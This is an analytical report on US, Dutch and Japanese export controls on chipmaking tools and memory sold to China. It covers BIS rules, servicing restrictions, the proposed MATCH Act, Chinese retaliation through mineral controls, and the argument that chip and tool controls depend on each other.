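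A standard DRAM cell measures three half-pitches by two, so its area is six times the square of the half-pitch. At a half-pitch of 18 nanometers, the area is 1,944 square nanometers, or about 0.0019 square micrometers. The new test therefore stays close to the old one for standard cells, as BIS intended. But it also covers a more compact cell that measures two half-pitches by two. At a half-pitch of 20 nanometers, the old limit would not have covered that cell, but the new test does because the cell's area is only 0.0016 square micrometers.

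Stacked memory can exceed the density test's limit even if each layer uses older DRAM. For example, an 8-gigabyte stack of HBM2, a generation of HBM from 2016, holds 64 gigabits on about 92 square millimeters, or 0.7 gigabits per square millimeter, which is more than twice the limit. BIS (2025) further amended the December rule in January 2025.

A seller that knows a fab in China makes advanced chips needs a license to supply anything under US jurisdiction for chip production there, from an etching machine to a replacement pump. The rule, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, also requires a license for chipmaking tools, materials and related software when the seller does not know which node the fab uses. Assembly, testing and packaging do not count as production unless they change the chip's technology level.

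This control covers the widest range of goods, but it depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know. CSIS calls it the strictest part of the October 2022 package but not necessarily the most effective, because industry sources described Chinese fabs buying through shell companies and partners that deceived American sellers.

### Named companies and American workers

Putting a fab on the Entity List removes the need to prove what it makes. In December 2024, BIS imposed extra restrictions on foreign-made tools, including many older types, for 16 organizations on the list. Nine of them were new entries and seven were existing ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

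A named entry also makes violations easier to prove. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments of tools to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary, according to the Congressional Research Service. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the tools' value of about $126 million.

Which companies the list covers still depends on policy choices. According to CSIS, CXMT is not on it mainly because toolmakers did not want to lose the company's enormous purchases. CSIS also cites an unconfirmed report in DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, that Japan argued against listing CXMT.

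BIS listed XMC, a memory maker affiliated with YMTC, but created an exception that lets suppliers ship it less advanced tools without individual licenses. A supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm each year that the tools are not making advanced chips. The exception does not cover servicing the restricted tools that XMC already has. CSIS objects that XMC plans to produce HBM in large quantities and could buy tools for older chips, then switch them to HBM later. The reporting requirements would help BIS detect such a switch, but only after XMC had the tools.

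The fourth kind of control applies to "US persons," a legal term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, as well as anyone in the United States. It covers tools outside US jurisdiction, such as a foreign machine with no relevant American technology. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require US persons to get a license before helping to supply the most advanced types of tools to China, whoever the buyer is. For fabs that make advanced chips, the requirement extends to a wider range of goods.

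The restrictions cover servicing as well as delivery. They don't cover purely clerical work, such as arranging a shipment, according to a summary in the National Law Review. In October 2023, BIS added a larger exemption for individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. An American engineer can therefore do work for ASML that they could not do for a Chinese toolmaker, subject to any other rules that cover ASML.

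### What BIS added in December 2024

The December 2024 rules added tools for making HBM to the list that applies to all of China. BIS controlled tools that etch the holes for HBM's vertical wires, if the tools can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide and work fast and evenly enough for mass production. The rules also added tools that deposit insulators for future three-dimensional DRAM, tools that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium, and certain wafer-cleaning tools.

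At the same time, BIS moved seven types of tools from the China-wide list to a less restrictive category, because fabs also use them for older chips. The seven included some annealing tools, which heat wafers to repair or improve materials. BIS then added many more tools to that category and to a similar one. The additions included inspection machines that find defects of 21 nanometers or smaller.

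Several additions were meant to make multi-patterning harder. BIS controlled machines that measure overlay errors and feed corrections back to a scanner, along with software that splits a chip's pattern among several masks. It also controlled upgrades that raise a restricted scanner's hourly output by more than 1 percent. A faster scanner makes up for some of the production lost to the extra passes that multi-patterning requires.

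BIS also clarified that a software license key needs the same authorization as the software or machine it unlocks. If BIS lists a company that has already bought design software, for instance, the supplier may need a license to renew the key. Without renewal, the software would stop working when the old key expired, so the restriction would take effect without the supplier having to recover anything.

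The rules also controlled HBM itself. BIS measures its bandwidth relative to its area:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimeters

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) need a license for China if their memory bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. Because the limit is on density, a designer cannot avoid it by using more, smaller stacks. HBM inside a finished AI chip falls under the chip rules instead.

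Memory stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter can qualify for an exception. HBM2 provides 256 gigabytes per second from about 92 square millimeters, a density of 2.8, while its successor HBM2E has a density of about 4. To use the exception, a seller from the United States or a partner country must sell directly to the designer of the product that will contain the memory and ship directly to the packaging site. The finished product must generally stay below the AI chip limits. If the packaging site is Chinese-owned, it must send the finished products back to the seller, who counts the stacks. If the seller finds a discrepancy of more than 1 percent, it must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and if it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

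According to CSIS, the restriction mattered to Huawei because the company had bought HBM from foreign suppliers, most notably Samsung. But Chinese companies had time to prepare. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM was a likely target, and by early August they had begun stockpiling it on a large scale, four months before BIS issued the rule.

In a companion rule, BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List. CSIS found that most were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, so the additions restricted Chinese toolmaking as much as purchases of foreign tools.

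### Controls on tool parts

Controls on tool parts most affect toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, because they need parts for every machine they build and can sell those machines to any fab in China. Fabs mainly buy finished machines, along with spare parts to keep them running.

Under the BIS rule on end uses, a seller needs a license to send China any item on the Commerce Control List if the item is meant for developing or producing chipmaking tools or their components, including tools for older chips. An American company may be free to sell an etching machine to a Chinese fab that makes 28 nanometer chips, but need a license to sell a listed part to a Chinese company that wants to build a similar machine. This difference lets American toolmakers keep some of their Chinese business while making it harder for Chinese competitors to replace them.

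The rule also covers parts that pass through other countries. An American company needs a license to sell a listed power supply to a Malaysian supplier if it knows the supplier will build it into an assembly for a Chinese toolmaker's etching machine. Without this provision, a Chinese toolmaker could avoid the control by having a foreign supplier do part of the assembly.

Many ordinary parts are not on the Commerce Control List, so this rule does not cover them. When BIS lists a toolmaker by name, the license requirement usually covers all goods under US jurisdiction, including these parts. BIS was slow to do this consistently. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC kept its status as a validated end user until December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. CSIS noted in 2024 that US allies had no comparable controls on parts for Chinese toolmakers, so these companies might still have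 been able to buy parts from suppliers in other countries.

A strict ban on parts would also hurt American and allied toolmakers, because some have components made in China. BIS gave such companies a temporary general license for less sensitive parts. In December 2024 it extended the license to December 31, 2026.

### A scanner for 28 nanometer chips

American rules would not require a license if a Chinese foundry that is not on the Entity List ordered an NXT:1980i for a building that makes only 28 nanometer chips. The scanner's overlay is above 1.50 nanometers, and 28 nanometers is well above the limit for logic. ASML would still need a license from the Dutch government.

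BIS applies the rule to the whole facility. If a foundry makes both 28 and 14 nanometer chips in one building, a scanner under US jurisdiction needs a license, even if the foundry promises to use it only for 28 nanometer work. BIS treats a separate building next door as a different facility, so if the 14 nanometer line is there, the first building can still receive the scanner.

A bridge between two fab buildings makes it harder to tell whether a tool needs a license. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers, often on overhead tracks, so a scanner in one building could print some layers for chips that the foundry finishes in the other. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat connected buildings as a single facility if the connection allows chip production across them, unless they can show that the building receiving the tool makes no advanced chips. It advised them to ask it for an opinion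 in such cases.

The foundry could also move the scanner later. That requires a license if it changes the end use or end user of a tool under US jurisdiction, but BIS may not find out about the move. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting buyers in China. The toolmaker's service engineers are often better placed to notice a move. BIS has told companies to investigate before servicing a tool that someone has altered for more advanced work, or one that may have arrived without a required license.

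Concerns about diversion extend beyond scanners to deposition, etching and inspection tools. CSIS quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which accused SMIC of ordering such tools for 28 nanometer production and using them for 7 nanometer production. The accusation is technically plausible because many of these tools work for both nodes, but it does not show how many SMIC diverted. BIS responded with eight new warning signs for exporters, including an order for advanced tools from a fab that supposedly makes only older chips.

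Companies can ask BIS to decide uncertain cases in advance through advisory opinions, which it rarely publishes. Industry sources told CSIS that these opinions had substantially expanded lawful tool sales to China. BIS generally writes them without the other departments involved in licensing, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly it applies its own limits.

### South Korean fabs in China

Samsung makes NAND flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, where it bought a fab from Intel. These plants use American tools and make memory that BIS counts as advanced, so without special treatment they would need licenses for new machines and even routine spare parts.

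BIS did not want to shut down an ally's factories, so in October 2022 it gave both companies a one-year authorization. In October 2023 it replaced this with open-ended approval under the validated end-user program. Chinese-owned fabs with similar technology faced a presumption of denial.

In September 2025 BIS removed the Korean plants from the program, effective December 31, arguing that the exemption had given foreign chipmakers an advantage over American ones. BIS said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not expansion or technology upgrades. Its general written rule was more lenient, with a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in South Korea and other partner countries.

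Supplying the plants through individual licenses would have been slow, since BIS expected about 1,000 additional applications a year. At the end of December 2025, according to Reuters, the US government instead gave each company an annual license to bring tools into its Chinese plants during 2026. The companies can plan a year of maintenance and replacements, but they lack the long-term certainty they had before.

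The case for limiting upgrades is that advanced tools in China are harder to protect from diversion and copying, even in a foreign-owned plant. But memory makers have to keep upgrading to stay competitive. If the Korean-owned plants fall behind, some of their Chinese customers may turn to CXMT and YMTC, which would gain sales and experience.

In October 2026, Reuters reported that SK Hynix wanted permission to send tools to China to expand a plant there, not just maintain it, as a condition of investing in a memory factory in the United States.

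## How US rules reach foreign toolmakers, and what limits that reach

ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron builds most of its machines in Japan. When either company ships a tool from its home country to a Chinese fab, the ordinary US license requirement does not apply, because the tool does not come from the United States. BIS can still claim jurisdiction under two rules. The de minimis rule depends on how much American content a foreign product contains, and the foreign direct product rule depends on whether the product was made with American technology or tools.

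Together these rules could cover almost every chipmaking tool in the world. BIS has applied them sparingly to Dutch and Japanese machines, because both governments want to control their own exports and because China can retaliate. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would end much of that restraint.

### One Dutch scanner under the two rules

Suppose a Chinese foundry with a 7 nanometer line orders an NXT:1980i, one of ASML's older immersion scanners, for $70 million. The scanner's light source comes from Cymer in San Diego, and other American companies supply smaller parts.

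Under the de minimis rule, BIS compares the value of those parts with the value of the whole machine:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished machine

A part counts as controlled only if it would need a license to go to the same destination by itself. If the controlled parts are worth $10 million, the US share is about 14 percent. That is below the 25 percent limit for China and most other countries, so the general rule would not give BIS jurisdiction over this scanner. BIS would have jurisdiction if the scanner were going to Iran or North Korea, where the limit is 10 percent.

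The 25 percent limit has kept at least one sale outside US jurisdiction. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Commerce Department had audited an ASML EUV machine, hoping to block a sale to China, and had found too little American content. US officials instead pressed the Dutch government, which let ASML's export license for the machine lapse.

In October 2023 BIS removed the 25 percent allowance for controlled American content in scanners like the NXT:1980i when they go to fabs that make advanced chips, so any such content brought them under US rules. BIS exempted scanners that the exporting country controlled itself, but the Netherlands did not yet control the NXT:1980i, so ASML had to apply to BIS for export licenses. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its own control list, and ASML began applying to the Dutch government instead.

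The foreign direct product rule covers a machine that meets both a product test and a destination test, whatever the value of its parts. A machine meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose main equipment is such a product. In December 2024 BIS widened this test for chipmaking tools to include machines that contain a chip made that way. A scanner has many chips in its sensors, motor controls and computers, and almost every chipmaker uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. BIS told exporters to treat even one chip inside a tool as a warning sign that the rule may apply.

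The destination test covers the most sensitive types of tools when they go anywhere in China, and a longer list of tools when they go to any of 16 organizations on the Entity List. If the foundry in this example is one of the 16, the scanner meets both tests.

Even so, ASML does not need a US license. BIS exempted tools shipped from more than 30 countries that had adopted similar controls or could be expected to, including the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption does not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia, so a dealer in Singapore would need a US license to send the same scanner to the same foundry.

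| Period | License for an NXT:1980i going from the Netherlands to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Before November 2023 | None, if controlled US content is 25% or less |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | US license |
| Since September 2024 | Dutch license |
| Under the MATCH Act as drafted in March 2026, if the Netherlands does not align | US license, which BIS would have to refuse |

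The exemption does not cover American parts that ASML has not yet built into a machine. A spare laser module from San Diego remains under US jurisdiction even in a Dutch warehouse. The US government can therefore influence ASML without claiming control over Dutch goods.

### What Japan and the Netherlands control

Japan and the Netherlands agreed to tighten their own rules after talks with the Biden administration in January 2023. In July, Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking tools, including machines for cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection. Exporters need individual approval to ship these tools to all but 42 friendly countries and regions. The Dutch rules took effect in September 2023 and covered immersion scanners from the NXT:2000i upward, along with some deposition tools. The Dutch government already required a license for EUV machines,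 and it added some measurement and inspection tools in April 2025.

Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules mention China by name. Officials in Tokyo and The Hague decide on each application, so a license requirement is not necessarily a ban.

The Netherlands had to write its own rule because the international list did not cover immersion scanners. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that includes Russia, agrees by consensus on which dual-use goods its members should control. Its list includes scanners that can print features of 45 nanometers or less, but this size is calculated with a process factor of 0.35. For an immersion scanner with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and a numerical aperture of 1.35, the result is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometers, which is outside the list. BIS uses a factor of 0.25, so its controls cover the same machine.

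In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands both imposed export controls outside the Wassenaar process. European Union law also lets a member state, such as the Netherlands, control additional goods for reasons of public security. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* therefore seems to overstate the legal obstacle when it argues that the two countries cannot impose controls that go beyond the Wassenaar list. Its argument that such changes take time and need domestic political support is more convincing.

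The main difference from the American rules is that the published Dutch and Japanese controls deal mostly with a tool's specifications, while BIS also restricts ordinary tools and parts when they go to a fab that makes advanced chips. Tokyo Electron may therefore ship an etching machine that is not on Japan's list to a fab that Lam Research cannot supply. American companies call this backfilling, because a foreign supplier takes the sale they had to give up.

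### Who may service tools in advanced fabs

The same difference affects servicing. American toolmakers may not service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The Netherlands and Japan allow this even for tools that their companies can no longer sell to those fabs. BIS's restrictions on individual Americans don't close this gap, because they generally exempt those who work for Dutch or Japanese companies.

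CSIS gives a somewhat different account, crediting both governments with significant and often discreet steps to limit supply and servicing at advanced Chinese fabs. Both accounts can be true if the governments have restricted some jobs or some fabs without banning servicing altogether. Neither government publishes its decisions in enough detail for outsiders to measure the gap.

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs because the tools need constant attention. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the tools in China's most advanced fabs to stop working within a year without this support. ChinaTalk disagrees, because most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese and could keep servicing the same machines for a new employer. Many of them work for local subcontractors.

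Chinese companies would have more trouble getting parts. An immersion scanner's light source is an excimer laser, which makes ultraviolet light from a mixture of gases. Engineers have to replace the laser when it wears out. Cymer and Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, supply these lasers. Beijing RSLaser might provide a substitute, and unauthorized vendors already sell copies of parts for many kinds of tools. ChinaTalk expects etching and deposition to recover more easily than lithography. It thinks the loss of ASML's machines could stop advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years.

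After the October 2022 controls, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the fabs of the memory maker YMTC, which kept making advanced flash memory. This shows that a fab can survive without American servicing, but YMTC could still get help from ASML and Tokyo Electron, so its experience doesn't show whether a fab can survive without any foreign servicing.

### What the MATCH Act would require

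The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act), sponsored by members of both parties in the House and the Senate, would press allies to adopt the American restrictions on both sales and servicing. The March text of the House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets out two kinds of control, one for types of tools and one for particular facilities.

Covered tools are those that China and other "countries of concern" do not make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list of covered tools must include every tool that already needs a US license to be sent anywhere in such a country. It must also include all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their overlay, as well as cobalt deposition tools, etching tools that work at very low temperatures, and tools that make the vertical wires in stacked chips. Officials would have to refuse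 licenses to sell or service covered tools anywhere in China, except in fabs that foreign companies already own there.

Covered facilities would face a broader ban on nearly everything the US government can bring under its jurisdiction. They include any fab in a country of concern that makes advanced chips, again except for existing foreign-owned fabs. They also include any facility that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned. The definition also covers subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures. Hua Hong makes mostly older chips, but its fabs would be covered because of their ownership, regardless of which chips they make.

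The text also sets the de minimis limit at zero for covered facilities and tools, and presumes that any chip inside a machine was made with the help of American technology. Under these definitions, it would be hard to design a useful scanner that falls outside US jurisdiction.

The March text gives officials the following schedule:

| Time after enactment | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Send Congress a list of covered tools and facilities |
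| 90 days | Brief Congress on talks with allies |
| 150 days | Issue the US rules, and either certify that allies have matched them or name those that have not |
| Up to 240 days | Final deadline, if officials grant the single extension of up to 90 days |
| 5 years | The law expires |

To get the extension, officials would have to show that an ally was taking concrete steps toward equivalent controls. If the ally still did not comply, the US government would apply its own rules to covered tools from that country. It could claim jurisdiction over the tools, restrict what toolmakers do with essential American parts, or do both. In ASML's case, restricting parts could mean requiring Cymer to withhold light sources from scanners bound for China.

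Officials would also have to refuse licenses for all servicing, defined to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice, at covered facilities. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers for scanners that ASML could no longer service. The March text seems to bar such deliveries to covered facilities, because it restricts parts as well as complete machines. The effect would depend largely on how strictly the administration enforced the law, especially against Gigaphoton, a Japanese company.

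If an ally later adopted matching controls, US officials could lift the US controls on exports from that country. They would have to restore the US controls if the ally weakened its own.

### Its standing in Congress

Accounts conflict on whether the House and Senate versions differed on servicing. ChinaTalk found the two identical in substance, though the Senate version put more emphasis on positive incentives for allies. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in chip lithography, attributed the servicing ban to the Senate version. The March House text also bans servicing, so the chambers did not differ on this point at that stage, though later drafts may have.

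*Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defense bill on December 8, 2026, with identical wording on export controls. The drafts keep the 150-day deadline, the five-year limit and the exemption for foreign-owned chip factories. They require a license for servicing at Chinese chip factories. How much that would reduce servicing depends on how many licenses officials grant, and under the March text, they were to grant none.

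The drafts differ from the March text in other ways. 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) lists the covered tools as including immersion scanners and advanced machines for hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding. Memory makers use bonding machines to join the layers of stacked chips, so these controls would affect Chinese production of HBM as well as processors. The exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs is likely to protect those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

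Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the text of the House defense bill was softer than the original but would still keep US technology out of several advanced tools that companies are now allowed to sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). He also reads the bill as barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, which would mean Congress was tightening chip and tool controls together.

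The MATCH Act was not law as of December 9, 2026. The House could vote on the defense bill that week, and the bill would then need Senate approval and the president's signature. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said shortly before the drafts came out that the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. Both drafts include the act, which makes a delay less likely but does not rule one out.

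### Whether to compel allies

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that current controls hurt American companies without stopping Chinese fabs. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act; Level the Global Playing Field* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes allied companies providing tools and servicing that American companies cannot, and Chinese buyers using front companies to get around controls on named organizations. A common set of restrictions would remove American companies' commercial disadvantage and leave Chinese fabs with fewer alternatives.

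McGuire adds that chipmaking tools are the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese one and the third-largest American one. These rankings show how much trade is at stake, but they do not measure backfilling, because the exports include tools that American companies can also sell for making older chips, and machines, such as ASML's scanners, that have no American competitor.

Supporters also want to protect the controls from future presidents. BIS can loosen its own rules, as it did for the H200, but only Congress can repeal a law. ChinaTalk suggests a law could also help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that they had no power to trade away the tool controls. But an administration that wanted a deal could still interpret the law narrowly or enforce it weakly.

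The Dutch government objects mainly that the bill would override its authority. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and said existing rules and agreements made it unnecessary, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma traveled to Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, IO+ reports.

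Consultation may not produce an agreement in 150 days. CSIS says both governments would need to work extensively with their legislatures to bring all immersion DUV tools under such a regime. It also describes BIS as poorly prepared for the negotiations because experienced staff have left and the bureau has reduced contact with foreign governments. If the deadline is too short for allies to meet, the US fallback would usually take effect under the law, rather than serving mainly as a threat.

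Allied governments can resist US rules that reach their companies, as they did in 1982. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the chip dispute is different because the United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years and neither country depends on selling tools to China for its security. It also notes that both countries have quietly accepted American use of the foreign direct product rule against smuggling through other countries.

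Governments that accept this may not accept US control over their own companies' direct sales. The Dutch government, for example, could welcome American help in stopping a smuggler in Singapore and still refuse to let BIS decide what ASML ships from the Netherlands.

The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML equipment. Another objection, raised by CSIS, is that cutting them off could worsen a shortage that raised memory prices by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The exemption for Korean-owned fabs would reduce the damage by letting Samsung and SK Hynix keep producing in China, but it would not help buyers who depend on Chinese memory makers. Because the bill is meant to limit those companies' output, it is bound to have some effect on supply.

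### Whether a ban would help Chinese toolmakers

ASML publicly opposes the MATCH Act. The company fears cascading effects across the chip industry, according to *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (Boero, 2026). Stan reports that ASML also told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation.

A ban could speed up Chinese rivals because a fab that can buy a reliable ASML scanner has little reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese one. If ASML cannot sell to that fab or service its machines, the fab has to buy from a Chinese toolmaker, which gains revenue and a place to test its tools. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but CSIS also expects further restrictions on DUV tools to speed up Chinese development.

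Supporters can reply that China is already trying to replace foreign tools. CSIS notes that in December 2025, months before the sponsors announced the MATCH Act, China told fabs to source at least half of their equipment domestically. Chinese lithography production still met only about 1 percent of the country's needs. A ban would give China more reason to build its own tools, but Chinese toolmakers would also need parts and technical knowledge that money alone may not provide.

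*Lithography War* argues that a servicing ban could help a Chinese toolmaker learn to build the scanners that China cannot buy. It estimates that about 350 immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion, are operating in China. ASML's engineers maintain them and receive machine data that the fabs cannot see, which ASML uses to improve its designs. If ASML had to leave, a local toolmaker such as Shanghai Aishengna could take over the servicing, study the machines part by part and gain access to the data.

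He also argues that selling China some immersion scanners keeps Chinese competitors out. He considers Nikon's scanners as good as ASML's, but Nikon still cannot get them into advanced fabs because those fabs have built their processes around ASML's. A Chinese newcomer would face the same barrier as long as ASML remained in the market. He therefore sees no urgency and expects the chips China can make with its current scanners to become obsolete over time.

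The argument about Nikon is less convincing for China, where the government can require fabs to buy domestic tools that they would otherwise reject. The argument about servicing also faces objections. Chinese fabs already have the machines, and a fab could give up one scanner for study now if the government thought the knowledge was worth the lost production. Many of the people who know how to maintain the machines are Chinese engineers who already live in China. ASML's departure would not by itself make hidden data readable, because a Chinese company would first have to get past ASML's software or replace it.

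These replies do not remove the risk. Engineers can learn how a scanner's parts fit together by taking one apart, but maintaining hundreds would also teach them how those parts wear out and how small adjustments affect production. ASML would also no longer be able to threaten to stop servicing its machines, which is its main way to discourage fabs from letting competitors inspect them.

The outcome depends on how long the scanners could run without ASML. Some experts predict that they would fail within a year, in which case China would lose much of its advanced production and have limited time to learn from working machines. China would lose less production under the ban, and its toolmakers would gain more experience, if Chinese engineers kept most of the scanners running. No fab has lost ASML's support on this scale, so there is little direct evidence of how long the scanners would last.

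### How China can retaliate

China's main means of retaliation is its control over minerals that other countries need. It produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, much of the germanium and about nine-tenths of the refined rare earths. Gallium and germanium go into specialized chips, fiber optics and infrared equipment. Rare-earth magnets go into electric motors, including those that position wafers inside scanners.

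The timing of several Chinese controls suggests retaliation, although Beijing justifies them on security grounds. China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium on July 3, 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its new rules for chipmaking tools. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS issued its restrictions on HBM and tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and related magnets. Some carmakers and their suppliers in the United States and Europe had to stop production lines within weeks.

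In October 2025 China announced controls that resembled the two American rules for foreign goods. They covered certain foreign-made items, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, far below the usual American threshold. China also claimed control over some items made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the foreign direct product rule. It planned to review export applications individually if the items would be used to make advanced chips or the tools for them, so the controls could have affected ASML and its suppliers directly.

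China's export controls also hurt China by encouraging buyers to open mines and refineries elsewhere, just as American tool controls encourage Chinese companies to develop their own tools. But new refineries take years to build, and a factory can run out of magnets in weeks.

The MATCH Act could provoke more Chinese retaliation. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add it and two chip bills to the defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). In April China had issued supply chain security regulations that combined its export controls and anti-sanctions measures in a single framework. CSIS expects a law like the MATCH Act to accelerate China's use of these regulations, and warns that the Netherlands would be exposed because its manufacturers need Chinese materials. A Dutch government that adopted the American rules voluntarily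 could also face retaliation, which gives it a reason to resist even if it shares Washington's security concerns.

### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 came ten days after BIS issued its rule on subsidiaries, usually called the affiliates rule. The rule covers a company if listed companies together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a toolmaker and another owns 25 percent, the toolmaker is covered because the total is 55 percent.

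The rule also affects companies whose business has little to do with the chip controls. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. CSIS reports that American pressure related to the rule contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take control of Nexperia. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages led to shutdowns at Honda plants in Mexico. The episode involved none of the advanced tools that the MATCH Act targets.

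Under a trade truce in November 2025, BIS suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its October controls on rare earths, each for a year. China kept its earlier licensing requirements for seven rare earths, and with them part of its leverage.

The American suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents the two-month extension as extra time for the truce. As of December 2026, the rule remains suspended. It will return after January 10 unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule.

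The March text of the MATCH Act would restore part of the affiliates rule by law, because its covered facilities include those of subsidiaries and affiliates, whatever the ownership share. BIS could not suspend those provisions in a trade deal, but it could still suspend the broader affiliates rule for companies in other industries.

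## The argument that chip controls and tool controls depend on each other

In early 2026 BIS eased sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, while the MATCH Act's sponsors sought much tighter limits on chipmaking tools. Whether that combination makes sense depends on how each kind of control changes what the other achieves.

Buyers in China can import AI chips or buy chips made in China with foreign tools. A ban on chip exports alone sends them to Chinese fabs, and a ban on tool exports alone leaves them free to import chips. Each control therefore tends to achieve more when the other is in place.

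This reasoning applies when the aim is to limit China's computing power. Some of the first people to propose strict tool controls had a different aim and wanted to keep selling China the chips.

### Withholding tools to keep selling chips

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* (2019), Saif Khan identified lithography as the main weak point in China's chip supply. He argued that without Dutch and Japanese scanners for nodes of 45 nanometers and below, and other advanced tools, Chinese fabs would eventually fall back to 90 nanometers at best, and China would have to import its AI chips. He also noted that a fab that cannot get scanners has no use for the matching etching machines, so a ban on one type of tool also reduces sales of other types.

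Carrick Flynn argued in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that controls on AI chips would work only if controls on the tools that make them came first. Otherwise, Flynn argued, the target country would invest in its own fabs and replace the imports.

His example was a ban on selling Intel's Xeon processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight. Its builders used Chinese processors instead, and within a year and a half of the ban it was the fastest supercomputer in the world. Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it usually takes longer than that, so work on the Chinese processor had probably begun before the ban, though the ban may have given it a larger market.

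Khan and Flynn combined these ideas in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020). They proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse licenses for advanced tools but keep exporting chips to China for peaceful commercial use, refusing them only to the military and the surveillance agencies. Selling to everyone else would give Chinese companies less reason to develop replacements, and the exporting countries could still decide which Chinese buyers got advanced chips.

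Khan and Flynn estimated that these tool controls would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, measured in wafers. Measured in transistors, which gives more weight to advanced fabs, the share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent. They got these figures by removing all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nanometers and below, so the figures don't indicate how quickly China could lose that capacity.

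The estimate also assumes that Chinese companies could not maintain their existing tools for long. Khan and Flynn cited the precedent of Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker that halted operations after American and Dutch toolmakers withdrew their staff in 2018. But by 2024 the company was increasing its output of an older type of memory despite the restrictions, according to press reports that CSIS quotes.

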